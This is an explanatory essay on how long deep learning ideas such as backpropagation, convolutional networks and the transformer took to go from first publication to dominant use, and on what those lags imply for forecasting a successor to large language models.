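# How long past deep learning ideas took to reach scale, and what that implies for a successor paradigm

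## The forecast and the comparison behind it

Some researchers doubt that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will ever become human-level AI, meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. They expect a different approach to get there instead. A forecaster who shares that doubt needs to estimate how many years would pass between the publication of the key paper for that approach and a working system at full scale.

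People who argue about how long a successor paradigm would take to reach scale mostly look at how long past ideas took. Many of the ideas in today's AI spent years in obscurity after publication before they became dominant. That delay can serve as a guide to the next idea, but it ranges from about five years to more than seventy, depending on which idea one picks.

### Two waits

The time between today and a human-level system of a new kind has two parts. The discovery wait lasts until someone first publishes the needed idea. The idea-to-scale lag, which is the subject here, runs from that publication to dominant use, when the idea is the default method for a stated kind of task. Dating either the publication or dominant use is a judgment call, and the choice of dates changes the totals a good deal.

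The discovery wait and the lag are easy to confuse. The common argument that human-level AI must be far away because nobody knows what comes after LLMs is only about the discovery wait, and it fits a lag of two years as well as a lag of forty. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the two separately in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). For the discovery wait, he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design underneath today's LLMs, appeared nine years ago, so the next idea of that size is perhaps nine years off. For the lag, he looks at the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Most of that time went into scaling up, which the big AI companies have now done. On this account, the lag could be short even if the discovery wait is long.

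### Networks, training and paradigms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, organized in layers of simple units. Training sets those values by running the network on an example, measuring how far the output is from the right one, shifting each value slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need roughly 230 days to do that many.

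A paradigm is a basic way of building AI systems that a field shares and refines. It covers what a system learns, from what data, and by what procedure. Until the early 2010s, computer vision engineers decided by hand which features of an image a program should measure, such as the direction of the edges in each small patch, and the program learned only how to sort images by those measurements. Deep convolutional networks, which have many layers, also learn the features, directly from the pixels. *Citations Are Late* (2026) tracks the change between these paradigms in 35,265 vision papers from 2010 to 2019. The share relying on hand-crafted features fell from 45% to 1%, while the share using deep convolutional networks rose from zero to roughly 79%. For machine learning as a whole, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) takes 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning.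 Researchers had been discussing deep networks for decades by then, but most thought the computation impractical.

A successor paradigm would have to replace or absorb LLMs, which are trained in stages. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of an online course on training language models, explains these stages with a cake analogy from a 2016 talk by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. The bulk of the cake is prediction, in which the network learns to guess what comes next in a huge amount of internet text. The icing is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good answers. The cherry on top is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In systems that act as agents, reinforcement learning may now use more computing than the cherry suggests.

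Some proposals for what comes next would reverse those proportions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people is unlikely to take a system far beyond them in fields such as mathematics and science, because new theorems and discoveries are by definition missing from the human record. They want systems that learn mainly from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver contrasted a student cramming for an exam with a baby exploring its world. Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs written by mathematicians over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks each step.

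Current LLMs learn both by imitation and by reinforcement, so the line between the two is blurry. But according to one reader's summary of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, imitation teaches a model something with every token (a word or piece of a word), while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. An approach without imitation therefore gives up a head start that takes relatively little data. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to do without imitation, and compares it to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from scratch by playing against itself.

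### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference-class forecasting means predicting a new case from the record of similar past cases, while ignoring most of what makes the new case special. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, and then estimates the new project's likely place in that distribution.

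The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this when writing down a guess similar to everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

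AI forecasters are in a worse position than that expert, who could remember a fair number of similar projects, including the ones that failed. They have only a handful of famous deep learning ideas to compare against, and those ideas are famous because they succeeded. Flyvbjerg also warns that it is harder to choose the right reference class for a new and unfamiliar technology, which a successor to LLMs would be.

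### Seven years or 41

An October 2025 exchange on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, shows how much the choice of historical case matters. It began with Yarrow Bouchard's post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), which argued against near-term AGI (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI). Most of the post was about the failings of LLMs, but near the end Bouchard discussed a paradigm that might succeed them. Bouchard thought that no one could know how long discovering such a paradigm would take, and that even one discovered soon was "extremely unlikely" to get from conception to a working AGI system within seven years.

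Byrnes replied under the post within hours, arguing that Bouchard should allow for a much wider range of lags. Byrnes imagined someone in 2018 describing an approach that amounted to a paper or two and that almost nobody took seriously, at a time when the best AI could not pass an eighth-grade science test. This person predicts that within seven years the approach will absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, fill 40,000 papers, and produce systems that pass doctoral qualifying exams in every field and solve new International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Anyone in 2018 would have called this extremely unlikely, but LLMs went on to do it. Byrnes does not think LLMs will become AGI and used them only as an example of how fast an approach can develop.

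Bouchard objected that LLMs had not become AGI in those seven years. People who believe they will usually expect it to take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. Anyone who believes LLMs will not become AGI can conclude only that a lot can happen in seven years, which Bouchard already accepted. This is a fair objection to using LLMs to measure the time to AGI, but it doesn't apply to using them to measure the idea-to-scale lag, which is how fast an idea can go from obscurity to dominance.

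When Byrnes pressed for the reasoning behind "extremely unlikely", Bouchard called it an intuition from watching the field and offered a different case. Bouchard counted 41 years "from conception to realization", starting with the invention of backpropagation in 1970 and ending with AlexNet in 2011. (AlexNet actually dates from 2012, which makes the gap 42 years.) Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how much each adjustable value in a network contributed to the error, and so which way to shift it. AlexNet is the convolutional network whose victory in an image-recognition contest led computer vision researchers to adopt deep learning. Bouchard later added a span of 73 years, from the first proposal of neural networks in 1943 to the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Another example was LeCun's guess that his own research plan, which began with a 2022 paper,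 would take until at least 2034 to reach human-level AI.

| Idea | Start | End | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017, invention | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 | *New Paradigms Won't Save You* |
| LLMs | 2018, first papers | 2023, GPT-4 | 5 | *Foom & Doom 1* |
| LLMs | 2018, first papers | 2025, abilities at that time | 7 | Byrnes, replying to Bouchard |
| LeCun's research plan | 2022, position paper | Human-level AI (a guess) | 12 or more | Bouchard |
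| Backpropagation | 1970, invention | 2012, AlexNet | 42 (Bouchard: 41) | Bouchard |
| Neural networks | 1943, first proposal | 2016, AlphaGo | 73 | Bouchard |

If the key paper comes out in 2027, the system would reach scale in 2034 with a seven-year lag, or in 2068 with a 41-year lag. Governments and companies would prepare very differently for those two dates.

The two cases are not independent, because LLMs learn by backpropagation and their seven years began only after backpropagation's 41 had ended. Bouchard counts from near the beginning of a long development, and Byrnes counts from near its end. Byrnes more or less said so later in the thread, agreeing that a research program needs far more than seven years from its first obscure paper and disputing only the time from its last obscure paper. Byrnes also asked how anyone could know that the right idea was not already ten years old.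 Many alternatives to LLMs have been in development for years or decades without doing anything impressive. If one of them is the successor, the idea has already been discovered and part of the lag before it reaches scale has already passed.

The economics blog post *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to use more than one reference class. If they give different answers, he says, "you need to do some more thinking". Here the answers differ by a factor of six. Bouchard doubted in the end that any of the comparisons was particularly apt, but he still put far lower odds on seven years than Byrnes did.

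### What the forecast takes for granted

The forecast estimates how long a new approach would take if human-level AI needs one. It therefore matters only if LLMs are not enough, and we cannot tell from the history of backpropagation whether they are. Byrnes states the assumption that they are not in *Foom & Doom 1* but declines to argue for it there. Alexander grants it for the sake of argument, to see whether distant forecasts follow from it.

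Bouchard did argue for the assumption, but with evidence from 2025 that now looks outdated. Part of that evidence was that LLMs had never produced a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight. Even LeCun, a leading skeptic, now gives them more credit than that. At a forum in Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that AI can now prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He still objects that LLMs lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world, and that robots struggle with household chores a ten-year-old can do without training. He expects the next advance to come from world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change if they take a given action. Other developers are moving the same way, according to ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots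 to physical AI* (2026).

The assumption still has serious defenders, but they do not all agree on how new the approach must be. Silver and Sutton believe that existing technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for learning from experience. If they are right, the change they want might arrive as a further stage of LLM training, without a successor paradigm.

The lag might also be longer if a new idea appears while LLMs are still improving than if it appears after they have stalled. Alexander argues that the leading companies will not risk money on a new paradigm while bigger LLMs keep getting better, and Byrnes expects one to have trouble attracting attention until it can do something LLMs cannot.

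## What counts as first publication and as dominant use

The idea-to-scale lag is a subtraction. If P is the year in which somebody first published an idea, and D is the year in which the idea came into dominant use, then the lag is

L = D − P

The dates of first publication and dominant use are both open to argument. Bouchard gets 41 years for backpropagation by counting from a Finnish student's thesis to an image-recognition contest. Other dates for the same algorithm are about as easy to defend, and one pair of them gives a lag of three years.

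### When the clock starts

The time an idea took to reach scale can reasonably be counted from any of four events: its first mathematical statement, its first use for training networks, the first convincing demonstration that it works, or the turning-point result, after which an idea that few had pursued attracts many groups and much money. For backpropagation, these events are up to 16 years apart.

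Seppo Linnainmaa, then a student at the University of Helsinki, wrote the algorithm down in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors. Computers keep only so many digits of each number, so every step of a long calculation adds a tiny error, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how badly each one would distort the final result. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, sets out the method. Number the intermediate results u₁, u₂ and so on, up to the final result y. Wherever step i uses an earlier result uⱼ directly, elementary calculus gives dᵢⱼ, the rate at which uᵢ changes as uⱼ changes. Let sⱼ be the effect on y of a small change in uⱼ. For y itself this is 1, and for every earlier result it follows from the later ones:

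sⱼ = Σ sᵢ dᵢⱼ (adding up over all steps i that use uⱼ directly)

One pass backward through the calculation therefore gives the effect of every number in it on the result, y. If uⱼ carries a rounding error, sⱼ measures how much that error affects y. The same algorithm works for a neural network, where uⱼ is an adjustable value, y is the network's error on an example, and sⱼ shows which way to shift uⱼ to reduce that error.

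It is valuable because it saves computation. The optimization researcher Phil Wolfe pointed out in 1982 that a careful method usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as a single run, however many adjustable values there are. Nudging each value in turn and rerunning the whole calculation would take a million and one runs for a network with a million values.

The saving is also a reason not to date backpropagation much earlier. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) traces the chain rule to Leibniz in 1676, but distinguishes it from backpropagation, which is an efficient way of applying the rule to big networks when many inefficient ways exist. Counting from Leibniz would give a lag of 336 years. A closer candidate is Henry Kelley's 1960 work in control theory, which Schmidhuber counts as a precursor. According to Griewank, a chemical engineering researcher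 named Ostrowski also discovered and used the full method about five years before Linnainmaa, but did not publish it until 1971.

One could also start later than 1970, because years when nobody is working on an idea don't show how long the work takes. Linnainmaa wrote the thesis in Finnish and published some of its results in English only in 1976. The work drew little response until Griewank, who had independently rediscovered the method in 1987, telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* distinguishes priority from paternity. Linnainmaa has priority because the thesis came first, but not paternity, because the neural network researchers who later made the method famous did not learn it from the thesis.

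The usual date for the first use of backpropagation on neural networks is 1974, the year of Paul Werbos's Harvard doctoral thesis, but it is a rather poor choice. Werbos had worked out the method for multilayer networks by about 1971, but the thesis committee would not accept the topic, so Werbos applied the method to a statistical model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation. The historical note *Who invented backpropagation?* finds only some preliminary discussion of neural networks in one section of the thesis. Schmidhuber dates Werbos's actual proposal to train networks this way to 1982.

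David Rumelhart reinvented the method that same year, unaware of the earlier work. In October 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which described "a new learning procedure" and showed that the units in a network's middle layers come to represent important features of the task. Hinton has since written that it is "completely wrong" to say he invented backpropagation (Synced, 2020). The 1986 paper was the convincing demonstration. It was also the turning-point result, at least among people who studied neural networks, because by the middle of 1987 backpropagation was their most popular algorithm for training multilayer networks.

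Deep convolutional networks won contests before the turning point in their adoption. Schmidhuber's group won a Chinese handwriting contest with one, DanNet, in May 2011, and a traffic-sign contest that August. The rush into the field followed AlexNet's win in the ImageNet contest of September 2012, 16 months after the handwriting win. Schmidhuber has an obvious stake in the dating, as he admits, but the contests did take place in that order.

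### When the clock stops

The end date is also ambiguous. It could be when an idea first enters commercial use, decisively wins a benchmark, becomes the default method in a field, or reaches frontier scale, meaning use in the largest training runs of the day.

For backpropagation, the early candidate for first use is a reader for handwritten zip codes. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network on digits from the US Postal Service. Its error rate was 1% when it could reject about 9% of the digits. A companion paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, covers the same work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, believes this was the earliest real-world application of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. The network had about 1,000 units, and the dataset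 had 7,291 small grayscale images. Both papers report research on Postal Service data, so 1989 is the date of a first practical application but slightly early for a first commercial use.

The decisive benchmark win is AlexNet's in 2012. Bouchard's date of 2011 would be right for DanNet, so the figure of 41 years is correct if DanNet is used instead of AlexNet.

A method that wins a contest becomes dominant only once other researchers adopt it. Computer vision researchers moved to deep convolutional networks during the 2010s, so 2012 is a few years too early to call them the default. The date of dominance depends even more on how broadly the field is defined. Backpropagation was already the leading method within neural network research in 1987, a year after the *Nature* paper, while most computer vision researchers used other methods. Schmidhuber means a broader group when he writes that the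 1970 method took four decades to become widely accepted for training deep networks.

Frontier scale is the least stable of the four, because a bigger training run usually follows a year or two later, and the history of the idea gives no basis for choosing between them. Byrnes used this kind of end date in his reply to Bouchard, where he counted from 2018 to the systems of 2025 for LLMs.

The table gives the lag for backpropagation in years, with 1982 added as the more accurate date for Werbos.

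| Start | Kind of start | To the zip-code reader, 1989 | To AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, Linnainmaa | First mathematical statement | 19 | 42 |
| 1974, Werbos's thesis | First use for networks, by the usual account | 15 | 38 |
| 1982, Werbos's later paper | First use for networks, more strictly | 7 | 30 |
| 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Convincing demonstration and turning point | 3 | 26 |

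None of these eight numbers is wrong, but it is misleading to compare a number from one corner of one idea's table with a number from the opposite corner of another's. A forecaster does roughly this when comparing 42 years for backpropagation with five for the transformer. The 42 years start in 1970, with a thesis that hardly anyone read, while the five start in 2017, when the transformer appeared in its modern form. Schmidhuber argues that he published a close relative of the transformer in March 1991. Whether or not one accepts that claim, counting from 1991 would be similar to counting backpropagation from 1970, and it would turn the five years to ChatGPT into 31.

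### The first obscure paper and the last

Byrnes and Bouchard faced a version of this problem in their EA Forum exchange. Bouchard had offered the research plans of LeCun and of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as better comparisons than LLMs. Byrnes objected to counting LeCun's timeline from the 2022 position paper. Bouchard replied that the examples were meant to show how two successful researchers think about the time between formulating the fundamental concepts for AGI in a paper and building it.

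Byrnes later split that time into two periods. Many research programs produce obscure papers for years or decades. At some point one of them produces its last obscure paper, and after that its results are impressive enough that people pay attention. Byrnes's claim that seven years could be enough applied only to the second period. Bouchard replied that the matter had already been discussed enough, so the distinction never got a direct answer.

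Bouchard and Byrnes were partly measuring different periods. Suppose someone first publishes an approach in 2005, it stays obscure until 2027, and it produces human-level AI in 2032. Bouchard would expect the 27 years from first publication to a working system, while Byrnes would expect the five years from the last obscure paper to that system.

The split matters a good deal for Bouchard's conclusion, though. Bouchard was arguing that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely, and that depends on how much of the time to reach scale still remains. A long total supports the argument only if the successor's first paper is recent or still unwritten. When Byrnes suggested that the right idea might already be ten years old, Bouchard answered, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" That answer is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with calling AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely.

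Byrnes's measure has a weakness too. Backpropagation stopped being obscure soon after 1986, about a quarter of a century before AlexNet. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski used it to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 adjustable values that appeared on prime-time television, according to *backstory of backpropagation*. Byrnes could reply that neural networks fell out of favor again before AlexNet, so their last obscure paper dates from around 2010. But then the measure almost guarantees a short answer. If the last obscure paper is by definition the one just before an approach becomes impressive, and the count restarts whenever interest fades, the measure includes only the final part of any long wait.

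Readers also cannot recognize a last obscure paper when it comes out. Someone reading the *Nature* paper in 1986 could not have known whether the networks it described would come into dominant use soon or only 26 years later.

### Two lags for each case

Each historical case from here on has two lags. The full lag runs from the first publication of the method itself, regardless of its original purpose, to the year it became the default for a stated kind of task. If nobody has established that year, the lag ends at the decisive benchmark win instead, which slightly understates the lag. The turning-point lag runs from the turning-point result to the same end date. For backpropagation in image recognition, the full lag is 42 years and the turning-point lag is 26.

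The turning-point result is close to what Byrnes had in mind, but it is easier to date because a rush of new groups and money leaves a public record and is visible at the time. Using it still takes some judgment. AlexNet, for example, was both the turning point and the decisive win for convolutional networks, so the lag between the two would be zero. In such cases, the shorter lag has to run until the rest of the field had switched.

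A forecaster needs the full lag for an approach that nobody has published yet, since it might go unnoticed for years. The shorter lag is the better guide once an approach has begun to attract wide interest. Byrnes considered a third quantity, the warning time that a skeptic would get. He guessed that if LeCun's program did lead to AGI, it would do so zero to two years after Bouchard began to feel some urgency about it. Bouchard correctly objected that how early to start preparing is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Warning time also depends on the skeptic as much as on the technology, so it can't be inferred from the historical record.

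### Dominance and human-level AI

Even a perfectly measured lag would not give a date for human-level AI. An idea becomes dominant by beating the alternatives at some task, and those alternatives may be poor, whereas human-level AI must match what people can do across the full range of intellectual work.

Winning the early contests required far less than proposed definitions of AGI do. According to Schmidhuber, DanNet achieved the first superhuman result in an international visual pattern recognition contest in August 2011, on traffic signs. It could only tell traffic signs apart. Bouchard's definition of AGI requires a system to match people in reliability, in handling unfamiliar problems and in producing creative ideas, and to learn from a single example wherever a person can. Another commenter, Nuño Sempere, thought this bar too high, because a system could automate all human labor while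 learning less efficiently than people do. But even automating all human labor is far harder than anything AlexNet had to do.

If H is the year in which a new approach reaches human-level AI, then

H = P + L + R

where R is the time from dominance to human-level AI. The historical cases contain information about L. They contain none about R, at least for a forecaster who thinks that LLMs will fall short. On that view, backpropagation, convolutional networks and transformers have all become dominant and none of them has led to human-level AI, so there isn't a single completed case to learn from.

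This undercuts Bouchard's comparisons as well as Byrnes's. Bouchard objected that LLMs had not become AGI in seven years, but AlexNet was not AGI either, and neither was AlphaGo. If the seven years are no evidence of how long it takes to get from conception to AGI, neither are the 41 or the 73 years. In the exchange, only the guesses by the researchers themselves, LeCun and Sutton, use the right end point. Sutton, whose plan also dates from 2022, gave a 25% chance of "understanding intelligence" by 2030, which may not include building it. Bouchard regards both guesses as goals more than forecasts, and Sutton said of the 2030 target that "we probably won't succeed, but you have to try."

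Byrnes doubts that a new approach has to become dominant before it can become human-level, so the lag may not even be a minimum. He expects the successor to consist of obscure papers until superintelligence is imminent. In that case, a human-level system could exist before most of the field had changed its methods. R would then be negative, and a forecast of P + L would be too late.

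## Three long lags: backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTM

Most of the evidence for long lags comes from three ideas. Backpropagation took 42 years to go from first publication to dominant use in image recognition, and convolutional networks took about 34. LSTM (long short-term memory, a network design for sequences such as speech and text) took 19 years to become dominant in machine translation. People used these ideas in the meantime. American banks, for instance, were reading checks with convolutional networks in 1996, 16 years before AlexNet.

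### Backpropagation with numbers

The rule for backpropagation, sⱼ = Σ sᵢ dᵢⱼ, is easier to follow in a small network with one input, two middle units (A and B) and one output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable value, called a weight, and adds the results.

The input is 2. The weight from the input to A is 0.5, so A is 1. The weight from the input to B is 1, so B is 2. The output unit multiplies A by 3 and B by −1 and adds the results, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. The right answer is 2, so the usual measure of error, half the squared difference, is 0.5.

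The backward pass starts at the output. With this measure, the error changes with the output at a rate equal to the output minus the right answer. Here that is −1, so a higher output would reduce the error. A affects the output through a weight of 3, so its effect on the error is −1 × 3 = −3. B affects the output through a weight of −1, so its effect is −1 × −1 = 1. Raising A and lowering B would therefore both reduce the error.

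The effect of a weight is the effect of the unit it leads to, times the number that passes through the weight. For the weight from the input to A, that is −3 × 2 = −6. Training then subtracts 0.01 times each weight's effect from that weight.

| Weight | Before | Effect on the error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | −6 | 0.56 |
| Input to B | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| A to output | 3 | −1 | 3.01 |
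| B to output | −1 | −2 | −0.98 |

With the new weights the output is about 1.45, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15. This calculation uses the chain rule, which gives the effect of an early weight on the output as the product of all the effects along the path between them.

Each unit in the 1986 *Nature* paper also squashed its total input x into the range from 0 to 1 with the S-shaped function y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The backward pass multiplies the error signal by the slope of that curve at every unit it goes through, and the slope is never more than 0.25. Over many layers or time steps, these small factors can shrink the signal to almost nothing, and LSTM was a response to that problem.

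Rumelhart and colleagues tested backpropagation on two small tasks that need middle units. In the first, the network received a row of six on-or-off inputs and had to classify the row as symmetrical or not. No single input is evidence either way, so a network without middle units cannot do the task. With two middle units, the network learned a solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The second task used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The network learned 100 of the 104 facts in them, such as who Colin's aunts are, and then got the other four right. One of its middle units separated the English from the Italians and another tracked which generation a person belonged to, although nothing in the input indicated either.

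LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described backpropagation as "by far the most widely used" method for training neural networks, and probably the most common learning method of any type. They added that a large proportion of commercial programs for reading characters relied on it. If that counts as dominant use, the full lag for reading characters was at most 28 years, counting from Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis, and the turning-point lag was at most 12. Backpropagation did not become dominant in recognizing objects in photographs until AlexNet in 2012, which gives the longer lags of 42 and 26 years.

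### One filter for the whole image

An ordinary network has a separate weight between each pixel and each first-layer unit. Even a small image has several hundred pixels, so a hundred units would need tens of thousands of weights. The network would also have to learn to spot a vertical stroke separately everywhere one might appear.

A convolutional network avoids both problems. Each unit sees only a small patch of the image, and units looking at different patches share the same weights. Such a set of shared weights is a filter. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduce the idea in one dimension, where it is easy to work through by hand. Suppose that a row of six pixels reads 0 0 1 1 0 0, with a bright bar in the middle. The filter looks at two neighboring pixels at a time, multiplies the left one by −1 and the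 right one by 1, and adds the results. Sliding it along the row gives

0, 1, 0, −1, 0

The 1 marks where the bar begins, and the −1 marks where it ends. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the result is 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, the same pattern moved one place. The filter has two weights, whereas connecting all six pixels separately to five units would take 30. Training works as before, except that backpropagation adds up the effects of a shared weight over all the positions where the network uses it.

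The reduction is much larger in two dimensions. LeNet-5, the digit reader in the 1998 paper, has six filters in its first layer. Each filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and has 25 weights plus a constant, so the layer has 156 adjustable values, which its 122,304 connections share. A layer that averages neighboring results follows each layer of filters. This blurs the exact position of each feature, so the network can still recognize a 7 with a slightly misplaced corner.

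Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had most of this design in place by 1980. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, borrowed it from a model of the visual cortex by the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. Layers of feature detectors alternated with layers that tolerated small shifts, and all the detectors for one feature had the same input weights. (Fukushima had already published preliminary reports in 1979.)

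Fukushima's neocognitron differed from later convolutional networks mainly in how it learned. It was trained without labels. Whenever it was shown a pattern, it strengthened the connections that had activated the most responsive detectors, then made the same change for every other detector of the same feature. After enough repetition, each pattern activated a single cell in the last layer, wherever in the image the pattern appeared. But without labels, Fukushima could not specify which differences between patterns mattered and which came from untidy handwriting.

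### Zip codes and checks

In 1989, LeCun's team at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network with shared local filters on labeled images of handwritten digits. The US Postal Service provided 9,298 digits from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. The team used 7,291 for training and the other 2,007 for testing. The network had 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on a Sun workstation. It misread 5.0% of the test digits.

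Guinness World Records lists this result as the *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* and gives its success rate as 95%. The title is slightly overstated, because the same laboratory had reported a neural network for zip codes the year before. People had chosen the weights of that network's first few layers by hand, while the 1989 network learned all of its weights.

The companion paper describes a different network, with only 2,578 adjustable values. Its error rate was 3.4% on a test set of handwritten digits and 700 printed ones. Since all the mistakes were on handwriting, the error rate on the handwritten digits alone was about 4.6%. LeCun and colleagues had cut the number of adjustable values by almost three quarters without losing accuracy. They also put the network on a commercial signal-processing board, where it read 10 to 12 digits a second from a video camera.

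Checks were harder to read than zip codes because the program first had to find the amount among the other numbers on the check. It could reject a check and pass it to a human operator, but a mistake would cost the bank money. Banks considered a check reader worth buying once it could read half of all checks with an error rate below 1%. The 1998 system was one of the first to reach that standard. On 646 machine-printed business checks, it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly and also misread 1%.

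NCR built the system into its check-reading machines, and banks across the United States used it from June 1996. The 1998 paper is inconsistent about how many checks it read, giving the volume as millions a day in two places and millions a month in a third. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's claim that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States. The daily figure seems more likely, because a tenth of the country's checks would be far more than a few million a month.

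Convolutional networks were in commercial use 16 years after Fukushima's paper and seven years after the zip-code network, but the move from digits to photographs took decades.

The check reader worked well from the start, but it did not persuade object recognition researchers that neural networks were the right approach to their problem. The successor to LLMs may likewise already be earning money at some narrow task, and people may think of it only as a tool for that task.

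### Why researchers turned elsewhere

According to Understanding AI, attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complex images went badly, and some researchers moved on, many of them to support vector machines. In its basic form, a support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two.

Support vector machines were then a sensible choice for a researcher with a few thousand images and one ordinary computer. Training one is a problem with a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find, and theorists could prove limits on how badly the machine would do on new examples. Training a neural network might instead end in a poor solution that no small change could improve. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues called this the most obvious drawback of backpropagation, although they found that it very rarely happened.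 In 1998, LeCun and colleagues still found it "somewhat of a theoretical mystery" that the problem caused so little trouble. Convolutional networks remained slightly ahead on handwritten digits, but support vector machines came close without any built-in knowledge of how images are laid out.

Networks with many layers had the worst reputation. They should have been the most powerful, but many researchers concluded that they were too difficult to train from random starting weights. In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh offered a way around this in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. They trained the network one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learned the regularities in the images, the second learned the regularities in the first layer's output, and so on. They then adjusted the whole network together, starting from these learned weights instead of random ones. Their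 network misclassified 1.25% of the digits in a standard test, compared with 1.4% for a good support vector machine.

This revived interest in deep networks among machine learning researchers but did not convince the wider field. An introductory AI course at Princeton in fall 2008 still gave at least one student the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. Layer-by-layer pretraining also turned out to be unnecessary for recognizing photographs. AlexNet did without it, although its makers expected that adding it would help.

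### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who created the dataset that brought neural networks back, was hardly thinking about them at the time. As a doctoral student, Li had built a collection of 9,000 labeled images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied data. After becoming a professor at Princeton in January 2007, Li wanted to build a far bigger dataset. One vision scientist had estimated that people recognize about 30,000 kinds of objects, and Li wanted to cover nearly all of them.

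Li took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Removing the verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns left about 22,000 things that could be photographed. Finding the photographs on the web was fairly easy, but somebody had to check each one. Li and a graduate student, Jia Deng, calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set.

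Other researchers showed little interest. A mentor had told Li in 2007 that the idea went too far, and when ImageNet was ready in 2009, the main computer vision conference accepted it as a poster instead of a talk. Li then set up an annual contest on a smaller version of the dataset with 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, each time with only a small improvement. The second contest drew fewer entries than the first, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

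### AlexNet

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition. It was much like LeNet-5 but had about 60 million parameters instead of 60,000. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers.

The training set contained 1.2 million labeled photographs. The team ran all of them through the network about 90 times, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, a type made for video games. Each card's 3 gigabytes of memory was too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the units on each card and let the two halves exchange results only at certain layers.

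*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also describes several changes that made such a large network trainable:

- The units used the function max(0, x), which passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a test on a smaller network, training went six times faster with it than with an older S-shaped function.
- The network saw randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the photographs, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though many of the copies were nearly alike.
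- During training, a method called dropout switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each step, so that no unit could depend too much on any other.

The contest mainly measured top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The figures in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* show how much of the winning margin came from a single network.

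| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, average of five networks | 16.4% |
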